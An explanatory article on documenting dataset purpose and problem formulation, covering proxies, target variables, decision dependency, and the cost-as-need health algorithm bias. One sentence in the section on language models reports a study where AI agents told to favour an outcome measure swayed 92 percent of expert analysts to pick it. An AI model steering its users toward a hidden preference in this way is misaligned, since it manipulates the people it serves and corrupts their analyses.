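# Documenting how a real-world problem becomes a machine-learning dataset, and why purpose statements matter

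## What it means to document the purpose of a dataset

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of recorded examples. A computer program called a model learns statistical patterns from these examples and uses those patterns to make predictions about new cases. Someone first has to decide what the model should predict. Documenting the purpose of a dataset means writing down which practical problem the dataset is for. Some researchers now recommend a fuller statement of purpose that also explains how the creators turned that problem into something a model can predict.

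Suppose an employer wants to use machine learning to find "good" employees for its sales staff. Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that the meaning of "good" is far from obvious, and that machine learning needs a definition tied to something measurable. The employer may really want personable people, but being personable is hard to define and harder to measure. Sales figures are easier to monitor, so the employer may decide that a good employee is the applicant with the highest predicted sales. The hiring problem then becomes a sales forecasting problem. This change is not a technical mistake, but unless someone writes it down, people who see only the spreadsheet of past employees and their sales will not know it happened.

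### The basic terms

Being a good employee is a construct, meaning a quality that we care about but cannot observe directly. The term comes from the social sciences, and Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that computer scientists should adopt it and the practices that go with it. In one of their examples, researchers infer socioeconomic status from income, wealth, education or occupation, and the simplest method is to use income alone. Income is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that researchers and practitioners often treat the construct and its measure as the same thing, which makes it hard to foresee where the two will differ. An employer who labels the sales column "employee quality" is treating a measure as the construct.

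The target variable is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, here an employee's sales. A label is the value of the target variable for one example. If a salesperson sold goods worth $340,000 last year, that sum is the label on that person's row. The other facts in the row, such as education and previous jobs, are the features the model uses to predict it.

Creators or users then usually divide the dataset into training data, which they use to build the model, and test data, which they use to evaluate it (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). In the hiring case, both parts are labeled with sales figures. A good test result therefore means that the model predicts sales well, but it doesn't show whether the people it ranks highest are personable.

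Whether a label is a proxy depends on the dataset's purpose. Google's *Datasets*, a page in the company's machine-learning course, distinguishes direct labels, which record exactly what one wants to predict, from proxy labels, which only approximate it. Direct labels are preferable but often unavailable. If the employer cares only about revenue, sales figures are a direct label, but if the employer wants staff whom customers like, the same figures are a proxy, and perhaps a poor one. Readers cannot tell which from the data alone, so they need to know what the employer wanted.

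Problem formulation is both the work of getting from the aim to the task and the result of that work. The series of decisions along the way is the translation. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a prediction task, which is only a mapping from features to a target variable, from a problem formulation, which ties that mapping to the goals behind it and includes how people will turn predictions into decisions. An employer who interviews the top tenth of applicants and an employer who rejects the bottom tenth may share a prediction task, and even a model, but have different problem formulations.

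Hardt and Recht argue that problem formulation concerns the people who build datasets at least as much as the people who build models. They consider the dataset an integral part of the formulation because the choice of dataset implicitly determines which problem practitioners end up solving. Anyone who downloads the sales spreadsheet and trains a model on its last column adopts the employer's definition of a good employee, knowingly or not.

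Dataset documentation is any text that creators publish with a dataset to explain its origin, contents and uses. The best-known proposal is *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020). The idea comes from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's datasheet is a set of questions that its creators answer in prose, starting with why they made the dataset and continuing through its composition and collection to its maintenance.

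### The recommendation

*The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), a University of Toronto study, examined the documentation of 60 datasets from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference that has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. The researchers scored the documentation against a rubric that draws on data curation, a field with roots in libraries and archives. Among other things, the paper recommends that dataset creators write purpose statements, explain how they translated the "real-world" problem into an "ML problem", and distinguish the initial formulation of the problem from the creation scheme, which describes how they built the dataset.

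In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed purpose statements for image datasets that show people, a year before Bhardwaj and colleagues made their recommendation. They wanted creators to state, before collecting any data, why they were collecting it, what the dataset should contain, which uses they would permit and who the intended users were. None of these items covers the translation, so an employer could fill in all four without explaining why sales should stand for merit. Bhardwaj and colleagues add the translation to the purpose statement, which requires creators to document a good deal more.

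Their main reason is that the translation involves many decisions and assumptions, and a reader who cannot see them cannot understand the context in which the creators framed the problem. They add that for some harmful models, the translation led to "bad proxy data" that misrepresented the real situation. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the user guide to a software package for assessing fairness, also traces many fairness-related harms to the way a real-world problem becomes a machine-learning task. Another, more practical reason for keeping two records is that teams often write the creation scheme after the data exist, and by then they tend to state their conclusions and omit the rationale.

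The Toronto paper covers all of this in one paragraph, based on earlier studies of data work. It does not test whether teams that document their translation end up with better proxies, but the hiring case illustrates what the two records would add. Suppose the company writes in the initial formulation that it wants salespeople whom customers like and who stay. It considered using supervisors' ratings, but only two offices keep them, so it will use each employee's sales over twelve months. Half a year later, the team writes in the creation scheme that it joined payroll records to sales records and removed everyone who had left within 90 days, because their totals were incomplete. Each record is reasonable alone, but a reader who has both will notice that the company wanted people who stay and that the dataset contains no one who left early.

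### Three questions that documentation can answer

It helps to separate three questions that dataset documentation can answer: why the dataset exists, how its creators translated the problem, and how they made the data. The scheme in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021), adapted from software engineering at Google, nearly gives each question its own document. A requirements specification states who needs the data and for which uses. A design document explains how the team will operationalize those requirements (turn them into something measurable) and the tradeoffs and assumptions involved. An implementation diary records the work itself, including whatever the team did not foresee. Two further documents cover testing and maintenance.

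| Question | A possible answer in the hiring case | Nearest document in the scheme of Hutchinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the dataset exist? | To help the company hire salespeople whom customers like and who stay | Requirements specification |
| How did the creators translate the problem? | Sales over twelve months stand for being good at the job; only two offices keep supervisors' ratings | Design document |
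| How did they make the data? | They joined payroll and sales records and removed anyone who left within 90 days | Implementation diary |

A statement of purpose explains why a dataset was created but not how its creators translated the problem, though it can sound as if it covers both. The datasheet of Gebru and colleagues opens with "For what purpose was the dataset created?" and goes on to ask whether the creators had a specific task in mind. The employer could honestly reply that the purpose is to hire good salespeople and the task is to predict sales. That reply leaves out why sales should indicate a good employee, what else the company could have measured, and who made the choice. The Toronto audit also treated purpose and translation separately. Every dataset in its final round met the minimum standard for stating context, purpose and motivation, but the group placed its advice about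 translation under "requirements", which it counted among the weakly documented areas.

A reader can perhaps sometimes work out how a problem was translated into a dataset from the stated aim and the published target variable alone, but only when the step between them is short. Guerdan and colleagues' interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care suggest that the final target is often not the one the team began with. The interviewees worked with whatever data they had, and one of their strategies was to swap one candidate target for another when the first turned out, for instance, to be hard to predict. Someone who sees only the aim and the final target cannot tell whether the creators chose that target because it was the best measure of the construct or because it was the one their model could handle.

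A careful account of how the creators made the data does not replace a statement of purpose either, because the notes on joining payroll to sales records would be the same whether the company cared about revenue or friendliness.

### Who needs the answers

A dataset's creators are the first readers of its datasheet. Gebru and colleagues advise them to read the whole datasheet before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and to answer each part as they reach that stage of the work. They also say that nobody should automate the process, because it is meant to make creators reflect. Automation has become more tempting since then. *CroissantMiner* (2026) describes software that extracts information about datasets into Croissant, a standard machine-readable format, and cites persistent gaps in documentation as background. Such software may well save labour in describing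 files and fields, but it cannot recover the creators' reasons if no one recorded them.

Later users need the answers because they were not involved in making the dataset. A second company might find the sales dataset and want to use it for hiring people to handle complaints, a job in which selling a lot may matter little. The company could not learn about this problem from the file format or the number of rows, but it might from a sentence explaining what the sales figures stood for. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not demonstrate construct validity, meaning that it does not prove that the data measure what they are supposed to measure. It may, however, contain enough information for a reader to see that they do not.

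Under the NeurIPS review form that Bhardwaj and colleagues quote, reviewers check whether there is "sufficient detail on data collection and organization", along with availability, maintenance and responsible use, and authors are expected to state intended uses. The form has no prompt about how a problem became a prediction task. The group proposes a dedicated documentation reviewer, who might at first read only the papers that others flag. Their own assessments took between 35 minutes and two hours per dataset, and about an hour on average in the later rounds, which could add up for a track that received 987 submissions in 2023.

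*Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act requires data practices for high-risk AI systems to address, among other things, the relevant design choices, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and the assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure". The idea that sales measure merit is one such assumption. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, as updated in October 2026.

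Gebru and colleagues say a datasheet may also benefit the people whom the data describe and those whom a model will later judge. In the hiring case, these are different people. The rows describe past salespeople, who may have accepted the tracking of their sales as a way of working out commission and never imagined that it would help to rank strangers. Andrews and colleagues want purpose statements partly to keep the use of data in line with what people consented to. The applicants are not in the dataset, but its definition of "good" may keep them from getting a job. If they learn that the company ranks people by predicted sales, and why, they can object that past employees' sales depended on which territory the company gave them. They couldn't raise that objection if they knew only that the company looks for good employees.

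## How a real-world problem becomes a prediction task

In most projects, choosing a target such as the employer's sales figures comes with several other choices, which people can make without noticing. In logical order, a team has to decide whose problem it is solving, whether a prediction would help, which cases the predictions will cover, which construct matters, which target variable will stand for it, what time horizon and threshold apply, and where the labels will come from. Each decision limits the ones after it. Teams rarely work in this order, but knowing the order makes it easier to see which decisions they skipped or reversed.

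### The decisions in order

Workers at a child-welfare hotline, for example, take reports about children and decide whether to screen each one in or out. Screening a report in leads to an investigation and perhaps to services for the family. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) uses this setting to study mistakes in problem formulation.

The problem here belongs to the hotline, which needs to decide which reports to investigate. A parent who has been reported might describe the problem quite differently. Whoever owns the problem decides what counts as success, which already rules out many possible prediction targets. Passi and Barocas give an example from US college admissions. A college can take a $20,000 scholarship, enough for one needy student's full tuition, and split it into four discounts for wealthier applicants who will pay the rest. To do this, it must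 predict how much each applicant is willing to pay. A college that wanted the most diverse class with a certain graduation rate would have to predict graduation instead.

The next step is to ask whether a prediction would help at all. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) treats a predictive model as one option among several, to be compared with what the organization would do without it. Without a model, a housing agency might rank applicants by fixed categories such as health needs or local ties. If the model would be used to ration a scarce service, providing more of the service might do more good. The comparison matters because results vary. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points, but an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning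 system for school dropouts suggested weak or no effects.

A team that decides to use prediction also has to name the action the prediction will inform, because the action affects what to predict. Zhang and Coston mention two possible aims for a job-training program. To serve the people with the worst prospects, the program needs a forecast of each person's earnings without training, but to serve those who would gain the most, it needs an estimate of how much difference the training would make.

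The unit is what one row of the dataset describes, which for the hotline could be a report, a child or a family. The population is all the cases for which someone will use the predictions. Together, these determine which records a team can learn from. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who was building a model to flag patients at risk of celiac disease in a general clinic. The model predicted test results well, but doctors had tested only patients who already looked sick. Its accuracy was therefore weak evidence of how well it would work for the clinic's other patients. The team couldn't solve this problem and dropped the project.

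For the hotline, the construct is a child's risk of harm. Once the team has named it, they can compare possible targets with it. When Guerdan and colleagues asked health-care interviewees to choose a target for "medical acuity", one objected to length of hospital stay, saying that staffing and crowding can keep people in an emergency department for twelve hours regardless of how sick they are.

Hotline records do not show harm directly, so Zhang and Coston use re-referral, meaning a further report, as the target variable. This proxy can introduce errors, but even a perfect proxy would leave another problem. Suppose 100 reports look alike on paper. Workers screened in 80 of them, services helped, and only 8 of those children were re-referred. Workers screened out the other 20, and 10 of those children were re-referred. A model that learns from all 100 records will put the risk at 18 percent.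 But a worker deciding whether to screen out a similar report needs to know the risk without an investigation, and 50 percent is the better estimate of that.

In symbols, X is what the worker knows about a case, T is the past decision (1 for screened in, 0 for screened out), Y is the recorded outcome, and Y(0) is the outcome that would follow if the worker screened the report out. The hotline needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention. A model trained on every record estimates E[Y | X], which mixes in the effects of past decisions. Zhang and Coston call this problem decision dependency. One remedy is to train only on the screened-out cases, since

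E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

holds under certain assumptions. The main ones are that, among cases with the same recorded features, the past decisions had nothing to do with how a child would have fared without intervention, and that workers screened out at least some cases of every kind. The choice of target thus determines which rows belong in the training data.

Re-referral cannot serve as a label until someone sets a time horizon, which is six months here. The right horizon depends partly on the action. A data scientist at a math-tutoring company told Guerdan and colleagues that they would look at year-end results after a broad change to the lessons, but at a single question or lesson after a small one. A threshold turns a quantity into a yes-or-no label, and determines which cases count as positive and which fall close to the line. It also limits which records can supply the labels,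 because records that are too coarse cannot show which side of the threshold a case falls on.

Labels may come from existing records or from people who assign them. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (Muller, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) describes labeling teams that included experts in the subject. Some teams fixed their labels in advance, some planned to revise them, and others improvised. Michael Muller's research summary, *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, adds that clients sometimes imposed requirements after a team had completed a set of labels. Such requirements can change what the model learns to predict, even if nobody thinks the problem has changed.

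### Translation as a first phase

The older account of this work comes from knowledge discovery in databases (KDD), a field that held its first workshops in 1989. According to Passi and Barocas, "data mining" meant applying the algorithms, while KDD covered the whole process, from turning a question into a data problem to using the results. Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth, who wrote some of the field's founding papers, warned in 1996 that much of the effort in a project can go into asking the right question rather than into the details of the algorithm.

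KDD researchers worried about people running algorithms blindly on whatever data they had, so they wrote step-by-step guides. The most widely adopted is the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM), from 2000. Its first step is "business understanding", in which the team learns what the business wants and converts this knowledge into "a data mining problem definition". Passi and Barocas complain that the guide hardly explains this conversion and that practitioners often call it an "art".

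CRISP-DM and similar guides treat problem formulation mainly as an early conversation among analysts, the managers who set goals and the technologists who look after the data, although CRISP-DM's diagram is a circle and it tells users to move back and forth between steps. That conversation has to get from a client's domain to a statistical question, a step the statistician David Hand called "one of the most difficult parts of statistical analysis" in 1994.

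*The Grind for Good Data* (2022), an interview study with 19 machine-learning experts, still treats design as a first phase, putting "data design" at the start of six steps in dataset construction. The researchers derived these steps by combining the interviewees' pipelines into one, which may have hidden some of the backtracking between steps.

### How "lead quality" became a credit score

Passi and Barocas found that problem formulation continues throughout a project and that the people involved negotiate it. From June to November 2017, one of the two worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, given the pseudonym DataVector. The researcher conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of field notes. The paper focuses on one project because problem formulation was especially visible in it. The researcher was not the lead scientist on that project.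 Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several others.

The project was for CarCorp, a subsidiary that sells "leads" to car dealers. A lead is the record of a person who wants to buy a car on credit but has a low credit score (300 to 600) or little credit history. CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying for them, but the staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at salary, and others asked whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and they narrowed lead quality down to whether the person could get financing ("financeability").

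Dealers approve loans differently, so one may finance a person whom another turns down. The team therefore defined a good lead as someone whom a given dealer would finance. The task became matching people with dealers, using the dealers' past decisions as the target variable. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers reported which ones they had approved, because they had little to gain from it. The data scientists said that matching was impossible without these records and told the business team to start collecting them. In the meantime, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

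They turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. US law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to consent because CarCorp does not lend money. But the company had approximate score ranges, such as 476–525, for about a tenth of its leads, from affiliates or outside lending agencies. Adding these ranges as a feature improved its predictions of financeability. The business team then wondered whether machine learning could predict the ranges for the other leads, which turned the feature into the target variable.

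The affiliates' score ranges overlapped, so they could not serve as separate classes. One affiliate might use 476–525 and 526–575 while another used 451–500 and 501–550. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested a shortcut. According to market research, and to some extent word of mouth, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. If only 500 mattered, ranges like 376–425 and 401–450 could go into the same class. A good lead was now a person with a score above 500, which turned the matching problem into a classification problem.

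This shortcut did not work for the 476–525 range, which contains people on both sides of the line. Someone with a score of 480 and someone with 520 have the same entry in the data, so the model had no reliable label to learn from. Many people fell in this range, and mistakes about them were especially serious because CarCorp wanted to find those just above the line. The other features didn't contain enough information to separate the people above the line from those below it. The data scientist tried several approaches, but the best was only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

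More data might have helped. The data scientist tried free tax statistics by zip code, but none improved the model. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but the team would have had to buy the data to find out whether they were useful, and decided not to. Two months later, the project ended without useful progress.

The data scientist blamed the data. One business analyst thought the business side had perhaps expected "magic", and that the real trouble was the population, because nearly everyone in it had poor credit, for thousands of possible reasons that no dataset could capture. Passi and Barocas notice that the analyst was now explaining why scores around 500 were hard to separate, rather than why it was hard to say what makes a lead good. A purpose statement that mentioned only lead quality would have left out the threshold, which the team adopted partly because it made awkward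 labels easier to use.

The two formulations would have treated borrowers differently. In the matching version, a person with a score of 480 would go to the dealer most likely to finance them, so nearly everyone would have some chance, although the company might still set a minimum. In the classification version, the same person would count as unfinanceable and might never reach a dealer, even if some dealers had financed similar people before. But matching would reproduce the dealers' existing preferences, including any biases, whereas a cutoff at 500 might lead dealers to consider people they had previously ignored. Passi and Barocas do not call either version fairer, since that depends on which values come first. They inferred these effects from the two designs and did not observe them in actual borrowers.

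The people on the project did not explicitly debate the ethics of what they were building. According to Passi and Barocas, business requirements, the available data and the cost of getting more shaped the formulation far more than anyone's moral commitments did.

### Making do with the available data

Other studies suggest that CarCorp was not unusual. In 2019 Muller, Lange and colleagues interviewed 21 data science professionals and ordered their ways of working by how much they intervene in the data. Some take data as given, while others capture, curate, design or even create them. Summarizing the study in *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, Muller explains that workers revise how they collect data as they go, and so change what counts as data in the project. CarCorp's team did something similar when it turned the score ranges it received into two classes. *Machine Learning Data Practices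 through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the Toronto group, cites the 2019 study for the point that the skills involved are often tacit, which makes the work hard for outsiders to see.

Guerdan and colleagues looked specifically at target variables. In late 2023 they asked each of their fifteen interviewees to recall a past project and then to choose a target for an invented one. The researchers describe the work as bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand. A data scientist starts with a task that the existing data allow and checks it against five criteria: validity (whether the target measures the construct), predictive performance, simplicity, resource requirements, and how easily the task transfers to other places. If something is wrong, the data scientist changes the task and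 checks again. The researchers identified five ways of changing it.

| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses the formulation of a similar project | Predicting whether a student's college grade average will exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams did |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes into one target | Measuring "academic work ethic" as the gap between a student's grades and the grades that test scores would predict |
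| Swapping | Replaces the outcome with another | Switching from heart disease to kidney function as a complication of diabetes, because heart disease was hard to predict |
| Bridging | Uses a cheap outcome and checks it against a better but scarce one | Using an early software lesson as a stand-in for reading ability, and checking it against the few available test scores |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition of the target | Revising the definition of a pet's disease with a vet, 20 to 30 times |

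By this scheme, as Guerdan and colleagues point out, CarCorp's team was swapping.

The interviewees applied some of the five criteria more strictly than others. Several had firm cutoffs for predictive performance. One would continue only if a model reached an AUC of 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were more flexible about validity, perhaps because no single number captures it. For example, the move to kidney function was controversial because the model's features were closely related to the definition of the new outcome. The data scientist accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but said the concern would matter more in a clinic.

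Guerdan and colleagues worry that standards can slip in this way with each new formulation. But they don't want teams to finalize the formulation before training a model, because data scientists often discover problems, and sometimes good solutions, only by working with the data. They suggest that teams set minimum standards for each criterion at the start. The CarCorp team, for example, could have decided in advance how well any substitute had to track dealers' decisions.

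The field studies agree that available data shape the problem at least as much as the problem determines which data people seek, and that formulations keep changing after work has begun. They differ somewhat on how much attention practitioners pay to validity. CarCorp's project ended because its model was inaccurate, while the celiac project ended despite an accurate model, because one data scientist noticed that the patients in the data were the wrong ones to learn from. Guerdan and colleagues say the data scientist's interest in biostatistics helped them notice this, which suggests another team might have gone ahead.

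We can't tell from these studies how common such problems are. Passi and Barocas report one project in detail, at one company. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed only data scientists, although the projects also involved doctors and teachers. They found their interviewees through their own professional networks, all in education or health care. People recalling old projects may also make their decisions sound more orderly than they were. In a larger study, *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?*, Zhang, Muller and Wang (2020) surveyed 183 people, but about how they work together rather than how they choose targets. Researchers would have to compare teams to find out whether one way of formulating problems leads to better targets than another, and these field studies were not designed to do that.

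### When a language model chooses the target

The fieldwork also studied people who made these decisions themselves, but analysts now often ask large language models to write the analysis. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which researchers randomly assigned AI agents an outcome measure to favor. 92 percent of the expert analysts who worked with the agents chose the measure their agent had been told to favor.

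Zhang and Coston tested whether models handle decision dependency correctly. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for the hotline and for similar problems in health care and job training, given a description of the data and ten sample rows. Without further guidance, the six models tested in August 2026 never wrote code for the hotline that estimated the risk without intervention. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 23 percent of their responses. Another 57 percent of their responses mentioned that past decisions affected the outcomes but did not correct for this in the code. On job training, the newer models' code made the correction in 78 percent of responses, possibly because the dataset is well known and their training data included discussions of it.

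A few plain sentences explaining how the intervention affects outcomes and when someone would use the predictions made a large difference. With this explanation, the newer models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses across the three settings, while the older models did so in a little over half.

An AI model graded the responses, though its grades for the newer models' code matched a human author's in 104 of 105 cases in the main check. A more important limit is that the study tested decision dependency, which has a known remedy that a model can apply once it recognizes the problem. Choosing a good proxy is harder to test, and Zhang and Coston did not test it. In their health-care task, even the code they counted as correct predicted the cost of a patient's care, which they acknowledge is an imperfect proxy for how much care the patient needs.

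## How a bad proxy enters the data and why tests miss it

CarCorp's model failed visibly because it could barely sort the company's own leads by credit score. A bad proxy can do more harm when a model predicts it well, because the model then passes its tests and nobody has an obvious reason to ask what the labels stand for.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital runs a program that gives very sick patients extra help from nurses, and it wants to predict who will need the program next year. The construct is a patient's need for care, written Y*. The hospital has no record of need, but it has bills, so it uses the cost of each patient's care as the target variable, Y. A model that minimizes squared error learns to estimate E[Y | X], the average cost of patients with the same features X. Y* does not appear in this expression, so the model learns about cost rather than need, however long it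 trains.

Suppose also that need runs from 0 to 10 and that the patients fall into two groups. Group A patients cost 1,000 per unit of need. Group B patients live far from the hospital and miss some of their appointments, so they cost only 700 per unit:

E[Y | Y*, A] = 1,000 × Y*

E[Y | Y*, B] = 700 × Y*

The hospital admits anyone with a predicted cost of 5,600 or more. A group A patient reaches that threshold at a need of 5.6, but a group B patient reaches it only at a need of 8. Anyone in group B with a need between those two numbers is not admitted, though an equally sick person in group A would be.

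The model does not need group membership as an input. If need stays the same from one year to the next, last year's cost predicts next year's cost exactly and already includes the difference between the groups.

| Group | Need | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5,000 | 5,000 | No |
| A | 6 | 6,000 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 4,200 | 4,200 | No |
| B | 7.5 | 5,250 | 5,250 | No |
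| B | 8 | 5,600 | 5,600 | Yes |

When the hospital tests this model on new patients, it finds no errors, because the test labels come from bills, as the training labels did. Testing each group separately would not reveal the fault either, because patients with a predicted cost of 5,600 go on to cost 5,600 in both groups. More bills would not help, since they would have the same fault.

The test can even favor the worse model. Suppose a second model's only feature is a medical examination that measures need exactly. If the two groups are equally common at every level of need, the examination gives no information about a patient's group, so the model learns the average cost, 850 per unit of need. It ranks every patient correctly by need, but its cost forecasts are 150 per unit too low for group A and 150 per unit too high for group B. On a test that uses cost, it therefore scores worse than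 the model that turns away sicker patients.

So the damage depends on the features as well as the labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that point the same way. Distorted labels did more harm to fairness in datasets whose features gave away people's group. In two datasets where the features revealed little, even the maximum distortion made no significant difference on the paper's fairness measure. (The paper calls these revealing features "proxies", which is a different use of the word.)

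The harm also depends on the kind of error. If both groups cost 700 per unit, cost would rank everyone correctly. Random errors are usually less dangerous than errors that follow a pattern, but they can still do harm. If someone flipped one yes-or-no label in ten at random, a model would learn that an event with a true probability of 90 percent happens 82 percent of the time. The cases would stay in the right order, but a fixed cutoff might fall in the wrong place.

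### What a held-out test can measure

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides building a predictive model into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how the recorded data (Y) will represent the construct (Y*). In the prediction step, they train a model to predict the quantity they chose. Held-out test data can check the prediction step but not the measurement step, because nobody has recorded Y*. A team that trains on cost without discussing that choice has still taken the measurement step, by assuming that Y* = Y.

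Researchers often make this assumption too. The same paper reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of predictive models. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the proxy and the target of interest as equivalent. They also assumed that people and models have the same information and that decisions do not affect outcomes.

Measurement error, the problem in the hospital example, is one of five sources of what Guerdan and colleagues call target variable bias. The other four (intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding) arise when decisions affect the outcomes that end up in the data, as they did at the child-welfare hotline. With selective labels, for instance, the data show an outcome only for people who received a certain decision. A court can see whether a defendant would commit an offense on bail only if a judge grants bail.

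The "Oracle Test", which Chouldechova and colleagues proposed in a 2018 study of hotline screening, is a simple check that needs no data. A team imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still worry them. In the hospital example, the model already predicts perfectly, so any remaining problem must come from choosing cost as the proxy or from how the hospital uses the predictions.

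### Health costs as a proxy for health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found the same fault in a commercial algorithm used across the United States. Health systems relied on it to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which offer dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess roughly 200 million people a year. The health systems assumed the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programs.

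The researchers obtained records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White and no other race or ethnicity. All were insured. Each year the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race, to produce a risk score. The hospital's system automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

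The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its target variable was total medical spending. It predicted spending well for both Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Health told a different story. Writing R for the risk score, the researchers tested whether

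E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

which says that patients with equal scores have equal outcomes on average. With cost as the outcome, this roughly held. With health as the outcome, it did not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. Laboratory results and vital signs agreed. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, as well as higher cholesterol.

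The reason was that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The difference was $1,801 per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible causes, such as difficulty with transport or time off work, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors perceive Black patients. Their data do not show how much each one contributes.

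To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The 46.5 percent figure is an ideal rather than a forecast, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which would not be available to a model in advance.

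A second experiment gives a better idea of what a different label could achieve in practice. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in their label, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3 percent | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
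| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted one another's outcomes reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Anyone who judged the models by how well they predicted cost would have picked the first. The industry judged algorithms this way. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, it used cost prediction as its measure of accuracy.

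The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same sample, features and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

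The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for need. A doctor has to see a patient to diagnose diabetes, so people who get less care may have fewer conditions on record. If so, the study probably understates the difference in need. It also doesn't establish whether the program helps the sickest patients most, the same question that arose with job training.

Later work supports the central finding. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) revisited the case with two simple models that differed only in their label. Training on health instead of cost reduced the gap by 0.47 chronic conditions (interval 0.35 to 0.58), a large change given that the average patient had 1.35.

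*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, tested a method on this case that looks for distorted labels by comparing how learnable they are in each group. It reports that 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the available data, were enough to pick the least biased of the three labels in the table above. But the method could only choose among labels already in the dataset.

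### Arrests as a proxy for crime

Arrest records are a bad proxy for a different reason. An arrest appears in the data only if the police learn of a crime, identify a suspect and act, so the record reflects what the police do as well as what the suspect did. US courts use risk assessment tools to judge how likely a person is to reoffend, but these tools generally predict arrests. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, the documentation of COMPAS, the best-known of these tools, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years".

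Plenty of evidence shows that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offenses. Some researchers have therefore preferred to use arrests for violent crimes, where the police have less discretion. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on police reports of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 US states. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White.

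Police arrested 56 percent of White offenders overall, compared with 42 percent of Black offenders. The gap was large for robbery (36 and 19 percent) but small for rape (27 and 25 percent).

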